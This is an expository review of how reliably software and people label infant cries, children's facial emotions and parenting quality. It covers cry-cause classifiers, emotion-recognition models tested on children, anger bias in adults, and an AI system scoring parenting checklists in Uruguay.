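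Televisions, siblings and clothes rubbing against the microphone make home audio harder to label. Training on recordings from homes helps. Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Tagging in Infant-centric Home Soundscapes*, built a program to recognise household sounds, including children's voices but not cries as such. Its F1 score was 0.11 when they trained it only on public datasets and 0.84 when they added home recordings. But the test clips came from the same 22 families as the training clips, so the higher score doesn't show how well the program would work in a new home.

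Because crying is rare, a detector that does well on a balanced test set can still raise many false alerts at home. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector catches 95% of crying windows and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On a test set that is half crying, like the one in the 2025 detector study, 95% of its alerts would be correct. In a home where the baby cries in 5% of windows, only half would be correct, because there are so many more windows without crying to flag by mistake. A parent who ignores some of those alerts may simply have learned how often they are wrong.

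### Where the label "hungry" comes from

Jazaeri and colleagues trained their cause classifiers on two public datasets. The larger, Baby2020, supplied 2,190 recordings of babies up to three months old. Each recording lasts one to seven seconds and is labelled "hungry", "sleepy" or "awake". Parents provided continuous recordings, which another research team later cut into labelled events. The smaller dataset, Baby_Crying, has longer, noisier clips and labels that include "uncomfortable" and "diaper".

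The labels in infant cry classifiers describe different kinds of things. "Sleepy" is a state, "diaper" is an object that needs changing, and "hug" is an action for the adult to take. Another label, "awake", is not a cause of crying.

The classifiers achieved macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 0.76 and 0.78 on their own datasets, but only 0.26 and 0.27 on each other's. Much of the drop comes from differences in their labels. According to the published algorithm, each classifier has three labels and the two share only "sleepy", so even one that recognised sleepy cries perfectly could score no more than 0.33 on the other dataset.

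The description of the data also contains errors. The class counts for Baby_Crying add up to 665, although the dataset supposedly has 371 recordings, and "hug" doesn't appear in its list of classes. The scores come from clips that someone had already cut to contain crying. In a home, a cry detector (here a retrained version of the one by Yao and colleagues) would have to find the cries first, and its mistakes would affect the classifier's results.

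Wu (2026), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, gives a stronger reason to distrust cause labels. Wu compared four public cry datasets and found 349 groups of identical clips that carried different labels in different datasets. In 292 of them, the labels conflicted over whether the baby was hungry. Some conflicts may reflect two people's judgements of the same cry, and others may have arisen when someone repackaged the files or renamed a folder. Wu couldn't verify which, so 349 is an upper limit on real disagreements between annotators. Either way, a model would learn from contradictory labels.

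Most of these conflicts involve Donate-a-Cry, a crowdsourced collection that researchers often use to test cause classifiers. After Wu removed duplicates, it had 457 clips, of which 346 had appeared elsewhere with a different label. Wu's baseline score implies that about 84% of the clips carry the same label, so a program could reach about 84% accuracy by giving every cry that label. Bonafos, Rouch and colleagues (2025), in *Speech transformer models for extracting information from baby cries*, tested five speech models on the collection and got accuracies of 84% to 86%. They call these results unreliable for a different reason: nobody recorded which baby made which cry.

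Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues collected their labels far more carefully. During 48-hour recording sessions, parents filled in a form for each bout of crying, noting when it began, what they thought had caused it, what they tried and what finally worked. The form let them answer "unknown", and they did for 11.7% of cries. The researchers excluded those cries from the analysis, which was reasonable for their purposes. A cause classifier without an "unknown" label would have to name a cause even for cries the parents could not explain.

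The researchers labelled each cry by what stopped it, so "hungry" means only that a feed stopped the crying. A feed also brings warmth and holding, so it may settle a baby who wasn't hungry.

### Whether a cry reveals its cause

Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues trained a classifier to separate cries of hunger, discomfort and isolation, but it did barely better than chance. They tested it on different recording sessions from those used for training, because otherwise it might have identified hunger cries by the background noise of the session in which they were recorded.

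The study also tested whether each baby has its own distinct cry for each reason, which parents could learn to recognise. Adding the baby's identity to the classifier's input raised accuracy from 36% to 43%, but some of the gain may have come from babies differing in how often they cried for each reason. Classifiers trained and tested on a single baby averaged 38%, with an uncertainty range of 17% to 65%. These results give little evidence that babies have such distinct cries, but some babies still might.

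The cries in that analysis lasted less than a second on average. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues acknowledge that the rhythm of a longer bout, including its pauses, might carry information that a single cry lacks. Bonafos and colleagues, from the same research group, partly tested this by analysing recordings averaging 51 seconds. They trained on all but one baby and tested on the one left out. Their five speech models identified the cause with 41% to 46% accuracy, and two beat chance by the researchers' criterion.

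Bonafos and colleagues nonetheless "remain unconvinced" that their approach can identify a cry's cause. They suspect that the babies were, on average, more distressed in some situations than in others, and that the models were detecting the level of distress. If the hungry babies in the training data had waited longer, for example, a program might label a loud, rough cry "hungry" even when the baby was furious about something else.

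A separate team, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), got an even weaker result in *ChildVox*. They tested six audio and speech models on the same group's cries, and the best reached a macro-F1 of 0.326 across the three causes, about what guessing would achieve. Some of the models had been trained mostly on recordings of children, so a lack of exposure to young voices can't fully explain the poor scores. Feng and colleagues add that labels for the cause of a cry are inherently subjective, which limits how well any model can score.

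Pain is the main cause of crying that models can sometimes identify from sound. Bonafos and colleagues' best model separated cries during vaccination from cries during a bath with 80% accuracy in one dataset, but none of their models succeeded in another dataset, which had only two cries per baby. *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries* reports that pain makes the source of the sound less stable, enough to make it harder to tell which baby is crying. This fits the view that cries signal the degree of distress, so "severe distress" would have better scientific support than "hungry" as a label in a baby monitor.

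Wu writes that makers of caregiving technology increasingly offer to tell parents whether a baby is hungry, tired, uncomfortable or in need of soothing. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues write that apps marketed as decoding cries are increasingly popular, despite a lack of basic evidence that they work. Both are researchers' accounts of the market, so they don't establish what the maker of any particular monitor claims.

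Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues also discuss a commercial database, Dunstan Baby, that assigns meanings to five sounds, such as "neh" for hunger and "owh" for sleepiness. Nobody had scientifically validated the categories. Researchers who later reviewed the recordings could extract only 83 usable cries from 39 babies, too few to rule out that a classifier had memorised them.

### What each word implies about the parent

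"Fussy" suggests mild distress that may pass, so it can make waiting seem acceptable. This could help a parent who might otherwise feel negligent for pausing to see whether the baby settles. But if "fussy" also covers crying, it could encourage a parent to wait when the baby is wailing. People also use the word to describe a baby's character, so twenty "fussy" entries in a log may start to look like a description of a difficult child.

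"Crying" is more likely to call for a response, but it doesn't specify which one, so parents can use what they know about the last feed or nap. The label also doesn't distinguish a baby who cries alone for half an hour from one who cries that long in a parent's arms, so a log that records only the crying would make the two parents look the same.

The label "hungry" goes further because it implies a missed need, and a time stamp can also make the parent look slow. An entry of "hungry" at 2.05 followed by a feed at 2.40 reads like a 35-minute delay, even if the baby was tired at 2.05 and became hungry later. In an illustrative example from Jazaeri and colleagues, one of their classifiers gives a sleepy cry a 95% probability of being hungry, which outweighs the other classifier's correct result. A parent who saw that label just after feeding the baby might offer another feed or doubt their own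 judgement.

A correct cause label, such as "hungry", saves an exhausted parent some trial and error. A wrong one does no serious harm if the parent treats it as one suggestion among several and it wastes only a minute. The label becomes more troublesome when the program stores it and a partner, a clinician or a court later reads the log as a record of what the baby needed.

These implications come from how people ordinarily use the words. The cry-detection studies measured accuracy, not parents' reactions, so the feared stigma has not been documented.

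### Research on soothing in daily life

Cry detection can also produce evidence in parents' favour. UT Austin's *Studying Childhood Beyond the Lab* (2026) describes work by the psychologist Kaya de Barbaro, whose team analysed nearly full-day audio recordings from 38 homes. The team found that the same mother's responsiveness to fussing and crying varied considerably over the day. A mother might respond at once when the house was quiet and differently when she was also looking after another child.

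Researchers have often treated sensitivity to distress as a fixed trait that a parent either has or lacks. De Barbaro says that responsiveness rises and falls "even in our most sensitive parents". She hopes this will reassure mothers who feel guilty about not responding every time, though she doesn't suggest that parents should ignore distress. If responsiveness varies within a day, a score from one bad hour is a poor measure of a parent's overall sensitivity, even when the cry detector is accurate.

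De Barbaro's team had people annotate thousands of moments by hand. Some of her recordings run up to 72 hours, and she argues that only automatic detection can feasibly find the relevant moments at that scale. A detector that is too unreliable for judging individual parents can still serve this purpose, because researchers can check a sample of its labels and estimate how often it errs. In published guidance, de Barbaro and two colleagues also urge researchers to ask when, where and for whom a detector works. A detector with high overall accuracy can still fail in noisy homes, in which case families in small flats with several children would get the least accurate labels.

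### Cries as a medical sign

Hospitals have a different use for cry analysis. Babies deprived of oxygen around birth can develop a brain injury, and doctors have known since the 1960s that some neurological conditions change how newborns cry. For *A cry for help* (2023), Onu, Latremouille and colleagues enrolled 2,631 newborns at five hospitals in Brazil, Canada and Nigeria, and recorded 30 seconds of crying from each on a smartphone. Several of the researchers work for Ubenwa Health, a company that develops cry analysis.

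A clinician examined each baby's nervous system around the time of the recording, and the result became the target label. This avoids the main weakness of "hungry", which is that it relies on a guess about what the cry meant. The neurological label also implies nothing about how well the parents are coping.

The model detected brain injury with an AUC of 92.5%. At a setting that gave false alarms for 20% of healthy babies, it detected 88.7% of the injured ones. That false alarm rate may be acceptable if the next step is a doctor's examination, especially where no trained person would otherwise have checked the baby. The model was better at detecting moderate and severe injuries (95.0%) than mild ones (88.3%), partly because the clinical category "mild" can include almost any abnormal finding.

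## Adult emotion categories applied to children's faces

Programs that label emotions from faces have mostly been trained on photographs of adults. Researchers now use them on children too, for example to measure engagement in lessons, screen for developmental conditions or help a robot respond to a child. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five of these programs on children's faces. Most did well on coached studio portraits, but they barely beat chance on video of children reacting spontaneously.

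All five models (EmoNet, EmotiEffLib, DDAMFN++, OpenFace 3.0 and LibreFace) learned their emotion labels from AffectNet, a large collection of mostly adult faces. Hallmen and colleagues found no record that any of the models had trained on a collection of children's faces. To compare results, the researchers converted every collection's labels to AffectNet's eight categories: neutral, happy, sad, surprise, fear, disgust, anger and contempt. These include "sad" but not "crying", so the models have to label a crying toddler with one of the eight.

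### Results on photographs and video

| Collection | What it contains | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| RaFD (children only) | 80 posed studio portraits | 66–96% |
| ChildEFES | 158 posed or induced expressions | 53–76% |
| NIMH-ChEFS | 533 posed portraits, ages 10 to 17 | 48–69% |
| CAFE | 1,192 photographs, ages 2 to 8 | 49–64% |
| LIRIS-CSE | Video of spontaneous reactions | 30–42% |

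A program that labelled every LIRIS-CSE clip "happy" would be right 34% of the time, and the best model beat that by only about eight percentage points. On a second video collection, EmoReact, the models' average AUC was between 0.54 and 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. Happiness was the only state they detected noticeably better than chance.

Children in these videos talk and move, and speech often changes the face more than emotion does. Each label applies to a whole clip, but the models classify one frame at a time, and most frames show a neutral face or one partway between expressions. Home video of a parent and child would have the same problems.

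The models scored 44% to 68% on AffectNet's own test photographs, about the same as on CAFE, so these results don't show that the children's age lowered the scores. Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare adults and children photographed under the same conditions.

### Why open mouths get the label "surprise"

In CAFE, the models' combined accuracy was 46% on open-mouthed faces and 69% on closed-mouthed ones. "Surprise" accounted for 65% of their errors on open-mouthed faces. The models labelled faces as surprise more often the further the child's jaw had dropped, from 7% of the third of photographs with the least jaw drop to 51% of the third with the most. On average, they labelled 56% of fearful faces as surprise and only 38% as fear.

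The gap between 46% and 69% is probably too large, because Hallmen and colleagues misdescribe the photographs of surprise. They write that CAFE's children posed surprise only with closed mouths, but LoBue and Thrasher (2015), who introduced the collection in *The Child Affective Facial Expression (CAFE) set*, report the opposite. CAFE's file names mark the other open-mouthed expressions with "open" or, for disgust, "withtongue", but add nothing for surprise, which may explain the error. If the surprised faces went into the closed-mouth group, they would have raised its score, since the models readily give the label "surprise". When Hallmen and colleagues leave out surprise and weight the other six expressions equally, the gap is 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

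People also label children's expressions less accurately when the mouth is open. LoBue and Thrasher asked 100 students to label all the photographs, choosing from the seven expressions in the set. When the child's mouth was open rather than closed, their accuracy fell from 75% to 45% on sad faces and from 86% to 40% on neutral faces. Averaged over the same six expressions, it fell from about 70% to 56%. This 14-point drop is within the range for the models, so open mouths reduce the models' accuracy about as much as people's.

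Some of the models' "errors" may therefore match what most people see. *Training Affective Computer Vision Models by Crowdsourcing Soft-Target Labels* (Washington, Kalantarian and colleagues, 2021) lists the 100 students' answers for one girl posing a neutral face with her mouth open. 66 called her surprised and 17 called her neutral. A model that answers "surprise" would be marked wrong on the test even though it gives the same answer as two-thirds of the students.

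### Retraining the final layer

The models' earlier layers convert a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, that describe the face. The final layer, or classifier head, uses these features to score each emotion, which in effect draws boundaries between the emotions. If an open-mouthed neutral face and a surprised face have different features but both fall on the "surprise" side of a boundary, moving the boundary can separate them with no change to the earlier layers.

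Hallmen and colleagues tested this by freezing the earlier layers and training a new final layer on photographs of 108 CAFE children. On photographs of 46 other children, the models' accuracy rose from 48–66% to 75–91%. OpenFace 3.0 improved the most, from 48% to 86%, so its features already contained the necessary information.

They then trained final layers on adults and children together, which kept most of the gain on children and lowered accuracy on adults by at most 1.5 percentage points. With EmotiEffLib, accuracy on open-mouthed faces rose from 49% to 85%. Training on 10 to 25 children, with about eight photographs of each, was enough to get most of the improvement.

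The gain didn't carry over to new collections. When Hallmen and colleagues trained on three of the child photograph collections and tested on the fourth, two models improved by about five points on average, one hardly changed and two got worse. The features of a given expression shifted in a different direction in each collection, so a boundary that separates sad from neutral faces in one collection can be in the wrong place for another.

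Differences in how the photographers coached the children may be part of the reason. CAFE's photographer made each face for the child to copy, then asked for anything missing with prompts such as "show me those teeth!" Open-mouthed disgust always included a tongue sticking out. A final layer trained on CAFE could learn that a tongue means disgust, and then mislabel a child who sticks out their tongue while concentrating. Training on examples of what the photographer asked for would also help explain how the retrained models beat the students, who had no such training and averaged 66% on the full set.

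### What a crying face might be called

Hallmen and colleagues didn't test crying faces, and their photographs included no babies, so any conclusion about crying is an inference. If the models respond to a crying child's open mouth as they do to other open mouths, they will often label the child "surprised". But crying usually also lowers the brows and narrows the eyes, which could make labels of anger, sadness or disgust more likely.

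Software trained on adult faces may also fail to detect lowered brows in infants. *Infant AFAR* describes a detector for individual facial movements in babies. On one set of infant videos, an earlier version of OpenFace detected lowered brows no better than chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of −0.08. The *Infant AFAR* detector, trained on adults and then on infants, scored 0.90. A version of the same detector trained only on adults still scored 0.74, so training on adults can't fully explain OpenFace's result.

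A wrong label would also affect what a video seems to show about the parent. If a model labels crying as "surprise", the child's distress goes unrecorded, and a parent who rushes over to comfort the child may appear to be fussing over nothing. Retraining the final layer to label crying as "sad" would record the distress, but would also attribute sadness to a child who may not feel it.

### How adults misread children's emotions

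CAFE's labels record what the photographer asked for. In many other datasets, the label is an annotator's opinion of what the child feels, so it depends on how adults see children. Amy Halberstadt, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and colleagues developed a test of how well adults read children's emotions, described in the university's *New Tool Assesses How Well People Read Kids’ Emotions*. Adults watch short videos of 72 child actors, half of them Black, and choose which of six emotions each child is showing. The team validated the test in four studies with 477 adults.

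Working teachers find mild expressions hard to identify. In *Teachers’ Beliefs About Children’s Anger and Skill in Recognizing Children’s Anger Expressions*, Hagan, Halberstadt and colleagues (2020) showed 43 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers 24 clips of children beginning to look angry. The teachers recognised the anger 43% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

Teachers who believed more strongly that children's anger can be useful were more likely to answer correctly. Each extra point on the five-point belief scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.82, with an uncertainty range of 1.08 to 3.05. But teachers' beliefs typically differed by only 0.4 points, a difference that would raise accuracy from 43% to about 49%.

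Adults also mistake other emotions for anger, and trainee teachers did so more often with Black children. Cooke, Halberstadt and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy and Anger Bias*, asked 178 trainees, two-thirds of them White, to identify six emotions in child actors. They measured anger bias as the share of the other five emotions that a trainee mistook for anger.

| Children shown | White | Black | Difference |
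|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 9.2% | 10.5% | 1.3 points |
| Girls | 4.8% | 8.1% | 3.3 points |

Trainees wrongly labelled Black girls "angry" about 70% more often than White girls, but the difference between Black and White boys was small. They also made this mistake more often with boys than with girls of the same race.

In an earlier study reported by NC State, Halberstadt and other colleagues showed 40 trainee teachers 20 Black and White adult faces. These trainees also wrongly saw anger in Black people. But *Masking our emotions*, a study of how medical masks affect emotion recognition, found that viewers wrongly saw anger more often in White adult actors. Its participants weren't specifically trainee teachers, and the actors made clear, textbook expressions. The bias may therefore depend on who is judging whom and how ambiguous the expression is.

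Cooke and colleagues suggest that false perceptions of anger could contribute to the harsher punishment of Black pupils found in earlier research. They didn't test whether trainees who made more of these errors went on to punish children more, so the link between this documented bias and discipline remains a plausible hypothesis. In a release about a later study of anger bias and adultification (treating children as older than they are), NC State (2021) urges teachers to respond to a child's actual age and not "the age they imagine them to be".

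The same error could affect families if annotators made it when labelling home videos. A child logged as "angry" seems to need discipline, or to have a parent who has failed to provide it, whereas a child logged as "sad" seems to need comfort. Halberstadt advises adults to ask children what they are feeling, but this isn't possible with babies.

### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

Hallmen and colleagues found that the models were about equally accurate on Black children (60%) and White children (61%) in CAFE. Accuracy was lower on South Asian children (53%), but there were only ten of them, and the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

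A model can be equally accurate for Black and White children and still wrongly label one group as angry more often. Suppose it labels 100 non-angry faces from each group and gets 60 right in both. Its mistakes could include calling five of the White children and eight of the Black children angry, with the rest spread over other labels. Cooke and colleagues similarly found no overall difference by race in the trainee teachers' accuracy, only a difference in how often they wrongly saw anger.

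Hallmen and colleagues don't report how often the models gave Black and White children a false "anger" label. They plan to release each model's prediction for every photograph, so other researchers could count these errors.

A model's score also depends on where the labels come from. A child in CAFE who posed sadness is labelled "sad" even if viewers see anger, so a model that copied the viewers' bias would score lower. If biased annotators had supplied the labels instead, the same model could score equally well on Black and White children because it had learned the annotators' mistakes.

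### Keeping disagreement in the label

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each category, instead of only the most common one. CAFE is well suited to this because 100 students labelled every photograph. Washington and colleagues give the example of a face that 62% of the students called angry and 25% called disgusted. One image of a girl posing sadness with her mouth open, which a single label would record only as "sad", got 30 votes for sad, 21 for fearful, 15 for happy, 14 for surprised and 13 for neutral.

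Washington and colleagues trained one model on the single labels and another on the soft labels, then tested both on 51 photographs of five other children. The single-label model did much better when judged against the intended pose, with an F1 score of 94% compared with 79%. But the soft-label model's output was closer to the spread of the students' answers, with an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.61, on a scale where 0 means identical and 2 means no overlap. The students often disagreed with the intended pose, so a model that imitates them well should get a lower F1 score.

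Soft labels would make it harder to treat a doubtful "sad" as a fact about a child, but only if the software shows the whole distribution across emotions. Many products display just the most likely emotion. Soft labels also preserve any bias that annotators share, and they can't include "crying" if annotators didn't have that option.

Cleaning the data can remove real disagreement too. When Washington and colleagues collected new labels online, they recruited workers for a second round only if they could plausibly agree with the workers' first answers. This excluded people who clicked at random, but it may also have excluded some who honestly saw something different.

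### Scores for pleasantness and appraisal

Models don't yet score valence and arousal reliably on new material. EmoNet's valence scores had an agreement of 0.68 (1 is perfect) with human ratings on AffectNet. Hallmen and colleagues found that agreement fell to 0.22 on EmoReact's videos of children and 0.21 on unfamiliar videos of adults, so the problem isn't specific to children. Retraining is harder than with emotion categories because the available datasets of children's faces lack frame-by-frame valence and arousal scores.

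Appraisal scores describe how a person evaluates an event. Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, used five:

- how unexpected the event is
- how pleasant it is
- whether it fits what the person wants
- how well the person can cope with it
- how alert the person is

Researchers recorded 52 young adults doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant controlled by a hidden experimenter, and compared them with older adults from a previous study.

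When Fournier and colleagues trained models on one age group and tested them on the other, those that predicted emotion labels such as "frustrated" and "relaxed" performed around chance on the young adults, and their results on the older adults were inconclusive. Models that predicted appraisal scores stayed above chance on both groups. However, there was strong evidence that switching age groups hurt both kinds of model by a similar amount, so the appraisal models stayed above chance largely because they had performed better to begin with.

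This advantage may not extend to children. All the participants were adults, and the most informative single source for the young adults was the words they spoke, which babies can't provide. Annotators would also have to guess what a child wants before judging whether events suit the child. A toddler being strapped into a car seat might score low on both "fits what the person wants" and "can cope", even though the parent is doing the right thing.

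The study gives another reason for caution about "sad". Six trained annotators used 23 emotion labels for the young adults, and "sad" was the only one on which their agreement didn't clearly exceed chance. It was also the rarest label, so they had few examples to agree on.

### Telling a vision-language model someone's age

Users of a vision-language model can mention age in the prompt and hope that the answer adjusts sensibly. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such adjustments match real differences between people. They asked 17 models to rate how pleasant 900 images were, first without mentioning age and then from the viewpoint of a young, middle-aged or older adult. These ages described the imagined viewer, not anyone in the picture, and none of the viewpoints was a child's.

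When given no age to answer as, the models produced ratings that closely followed people's average ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.89. When told to answer as an older adult, 16 of the 17 models rated the images as less pleasant on average than when told to answer as a young adult. Ridoy and colleagues compared the models' age differences with those in ratings from 822 people aged 18 to 74, after allowing for how pleasant each image was overall. The correlation was between −0.03 and 0.09. Because the human ratings were noisy, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.6.

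The mismatch was clearest on 54 images that people found pleasant but that the collection's makers had marked as sensitive. The older viewpoint lowered the models' ratings by an average of 0.85 points on a seven-point scale, whereas older people rated these images 0.44 points higher than younger people did. Only 41 of the raters were 60 or over, so the size of the difference between older and younger people is uncertain.

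The models' age adjustments resembled one another (average correlation 0.43) much more than they resembled the human differences, so agreement among several models is weak evidence that an adjustment is right. If adding "six months old" to a prompt changes the label from "angry" to "sad", the model has used the age, but developers would still need to check the new label against independent evidence about babies.

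## Scoring parents for warmth and sensitivity

The labels discussed so far describe the child, but they could imply a judgement about the parent. Psychologists also label parents directly. A trained observer watches a parent and child together, usually on video, and scores the adult for qualities such as warmth or sensitivity. Researchers use these caregiver-quality labels to study how children develop, and some clinical services use them to decide which families need help and whether the help worked.

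Scoring is slow and scorers need training, so developers are trying to automate it. In a 2026 test on families in Uruguay, an AI system matched experts on about half of its scores. The main predictor of the system's errors was how much interpretation an item required.

### What sensitivity means

The idea of sensitivity comes from Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who observed mothers and babies in Uganda and later in Baltimore. Ainsworth helped develop attachment theory, which holds that babies explore more confidently when they can rely on a caregiver to respond. Ainsworth, in *Maternal Sensitivity Scales*, last revised in 1969, divides sensitivity into four parts:

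- noticing the baby's signals
- interpreting them accurately
- responding appropriately
- responding promptly

An observer combines these into one score from 1 to 9. A mother who scores 9 notices even subtle signals and nearly always gives the baby what those signals indicate. One who scores 5 is sensitive more often than not but surprisingly insensitive at times, and one who scores 1 acts almost entirely on her own wishes and moods.

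Ainsworth's measure of sensitivity is quite different from a response rate. A mother who always offers a feed at the slightest movement of her baby's mouth would have an excellent response rate, but Ainsworth would count her as misreading the baby if the movements didn't mean hunger. Ainsworth also thought a sensitive mother could sometimes refuse what the baby wants, as long as she acknowledged the request and offered something else.

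Much of what observers judge on Ainsworth's sensitivity scale isn't visible on video. In one of her examples, a mother who doesn't want to attend to her fussing baby decides that he is tired and puts him to bed. To recognise this as a misreading, an observer would need to know when the baby last slept and, harder still, what the mother wanted. An observer may also have to judge a mother's motives as well as her actions when considering a score of 3, because its description includes mothers who understand the baby but find his request inconvenient or are determined not to "spoil" him.

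Ainsworth moralises openly in the scale. She writes that a mother who "thinks by the clock" shows little or no consideration for her baby's tempo, a judgement that a mother who works fixed shifts might reasonably resent.

Ainsworth designed the scales for more than 12 hours of observation at home. In a note with the online copy, an editor warns that 10 to 15 minutes is very unlikely to be enough to learn how a mother and baby typically behave. De Barbaro's finding that the same mother's responsiveness varies over a day supports this. But researchers using newer scales have found that scores from five minutes of video can agree well between observers and predict later problems to some extent. A short video can therefore be useful for comparing groups of families even if it gives a poor picture of any one family.

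### Two items from a parenting checklist

With PICCOLO (Parenting Interactions with Children: Checklist of Observations Linked to Outcomes), an observer scores 29 items instead of making a single judgement. According to *Spanish Validation of the PICCOLO* (Vilaseca, Rivero and colleagues, 2019), the observer watches about ten minutes of play and scores each item 0 if the behaviour is absent, 1 if it is brief or just emerging, and 2 if it is clear and frequent. The items cover affection, responsiveness, encouragement and teaching, and the total ranges from 0 to 58. Its makers developed the checklist using recordings of more than 2,000 low-income families in the United States.

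*Severity of developmental delay and parenting behavior in toddlers with neurodevelopmental disabilities* quotes two items that require very different amounts of inference:

| | "Labels objects or actions for the child" | "Shows emotional warmth" |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Words such as "cup" or "you're pouring" | Tone of voice, face, touch and posture taken together |
| What the annotator needs to know | The language the parent is speaking | How this parent, and people in this community, show affection |
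| Difference between 1 and 2 | How often and how clearly the parent does it | How strong the warmth seems |

Two annotators who disagree about a word count can replay the video and count again, but replaying it may not settle whether the parent was warm, because they might agree on every smile and touch and still judge the parent's warmth differently.

An item about speech can also be hard to score. In the Spanish study, pairs of observers gave the same score 80% of the time on average, but agreement on individual items ranged from 54% to 95%. "Verbally encourages child's efforts" had the lowest agreement and was the only item below 60%. An observer who hears "nearly, try the other way" still has to decide whether it encourages the child or corrects them. The observers were all psychologists specialising in child development, and had trained until they agreed on at least 80% of scores.

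PICCOLO is designed around parents' strengths, so its items describe helpful behaviour. This reduces the risk of stigma, because a practitioner can start with what the parent does well and never has to call anyone "hostile" or "insensitive". A score of 0 can still be misleading, though. For example, a parent might sensibly keep quiet for ten minutes while their toddler is absorbed in a puzzle, and would get 0 for labelling objects.

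### The NICHD scales and sleepy babies

The NICHD scales, named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, use broader labels. Observers rate nine qualities of the parent, including sensitivity, intrusiveness, detachment and positive regard, from 1 ("not at all characteristic") to 5 ("highly characteristic"). They also rate the baby's mood and behaviour, and how well the pair interact.

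Researchers recently tested the scales on 275 parents receiving specialist mental health care in England, and their babies. Each parent played with the baby without toys, shared a book and changed the baby's clothes, spending two to three minutes on each activity. The researchers wanted to know whether clinics could use a short version, and whether the scales worked for babies under three months, who are younger than the scales were meant for.

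Three observers rated a sample of 38 of these younger babies and their parents. The reliability of their ratings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for overall sensitivity but only 0.48 for intrusiveness. These figures describe the average of three observers' ratings, whereas a clinic would probably have only one observer. A standard formula converts the reliability of a three-person average, R, to that of one person:

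reliability of one observer = R / (3 − 2R)

This gives about 0.59 for sensitivity and 0.24 for intrusiveness. In the same project's monthly checks, which covered babies up to a year old, trained observers had achieved reliabilities of 0.96 for sensitivity and 0.97 for intrusiveness.

The researchers suspect that drowsiness explains part of the difference. A parent who keeps trying to rouse a sleepy baby for the camera may look intrusive to one observer and cooperative to another. If a clinic recorded only the score, the record would label the parent intrusive, even though the filming had helped cause the behaviour.

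Observers could also answer "could not code". For sensitivity to distress, the reference observer did so in about half of the recordings of these younger babies, usually because the baby never became distressed. An AI system without this option would have to score the parent's response to distress that didn't occur.

### An AI system scores families in Uruguay

Amorocho, Balsa and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive inference as the main predictor of AI reliability*, tested whether AI could take over PICCOLO scoring. Their system, GABRIEL, is a multi-agent pipeline, meaning that several AI components each do part of the job and pass on their results. It scored 22 PICCOLO items on 156 ten-minute recordings of free play in Uruguay, and the researchers compared its scores with an expert consensus.

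The researchers classed each item as requiring low, medium or high inference before they saw GABRIEL's results, so its errors could not influence which items they called "high inference".

After the final round of adjustments, GABRIEL gave the same score as the experts 50.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.216. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. The Spanish observers' 80% agreement is a rough guide to what people can achieve, but they scored different families and were compared with each other rather than with a consensus.

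To compare errors across items, Amorocho and colleagues used a normalised error:

normalised error = average squared gap between the scores / variance of scores on that item

Errors differed between the three inference classes far more than chance would explain, and the pattern persisted in later versions of the system. The test statistic was 308.70, well above the usual threshold of about 6. But this statistic grows with the number of scores, so it doesn't show how large the differences were. If the test used each of the 3,432 possible scores once (22 items for 156 recordings), inference class would account for only about 9% of the variation in the ranked errors, even if it was the best predictor the researchers found.

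The normalisation could also exaggerate the effect of inference. Suppose GABRIEL's scores are wrong by one point on 30% of recordings for each of two items. If experts' scores on the first item are spread evenly over 0, 1 and 2, its normalised error is 0.45. If experts give 90% of parents a 2 on the second item and the rest a 1, its normalised error is 3.3. If most parents scored similarly on the high-inference items, some of the apparent effect of inference would come from the normalisation.

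GABRIEL also gave too many 1s and too few 2s. When a parent who clearly and often shows warmth gets a 1 instead of a 2, the score describes a strength as only "brief" or "emerging". If this happened on half of the 22 items, a parent with a perfect 44 would drop to 33. If a system gives a 1 instead of a 0, a family that needs help may look as if it is managing.

Amorocho and colleagues found no systematic differences in GABRIEL's squared errors by sex, age or the mother's education. This is encouraging, but squared errors don't show whether scores were too high or too low. If a system scored less educated mothers one point too low and more educated mothers one point too high, both groups would have the same average squared error.

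The researchers conclude that AI is promising for detecting concrete behaviour, but that experts should still make the high-inference judgements. Asia Research News' *AI can observe child behaviour* reports a similar result from researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They found that AI could reliably identify behavioural cues between parents and children, but interpreting them still took an expert. Research on classrooms suggests one possible reason. When a judgement required a lot of inference, language models that rated lessons from text tended to rely more on explicit words than on context. A model that did the same with parents might score one who says "I love you" as warmer than one who silently strokes the child's hair.

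### A mirror that also gives scores

GABRIEL's developers call it a "reflective mirror" and didn't build it to judge parents. *Scaffolding the Scaffolder* describes an earlier version for families in Colombia, who filmed themselves on a smartphone while reading a picture book with their child. Afterwards, the system described key moments, gave scores, and wrote a short reflection on the parent's strengths and one thing to consider. It never speaks to the child or tells the parent what to do during the reading.

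Many families have no access to a psychologist who could watch a video with them, so even imperfect feedback might be useful. Parents can also reject a comment that misreads the situation, but this doesn't protect them if the scores reach someone who wasn't there, such as a caseworker choosing between families.

As the developers added more psychological theory, the system's scores moved closer to those of human observers, but even the most theoretically advanced version didn't fully reproduce them. The developers see this difference as a possible strength, because people have biases and AI may detect patterns they miss, but it may also be the system's error. To find out, researchers would need evidence independent of both sets of scores, such as whether the AI's scores predict children's later language better than the observers' do.

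The families most likely to receive such tools may also have the most to lose from a bad score. *Calling All Parents* describes a Uruguayan parenting programme for highly vulnerable families with children up to age three. The programme combines phone calls, messages, a chatbot and an AI tool, and also helps families claim government benefits. That is a good reason to offer it, but a family that depends on an organisation for help may find it hard to refuse to be filmed or scored.

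### Explaining a score

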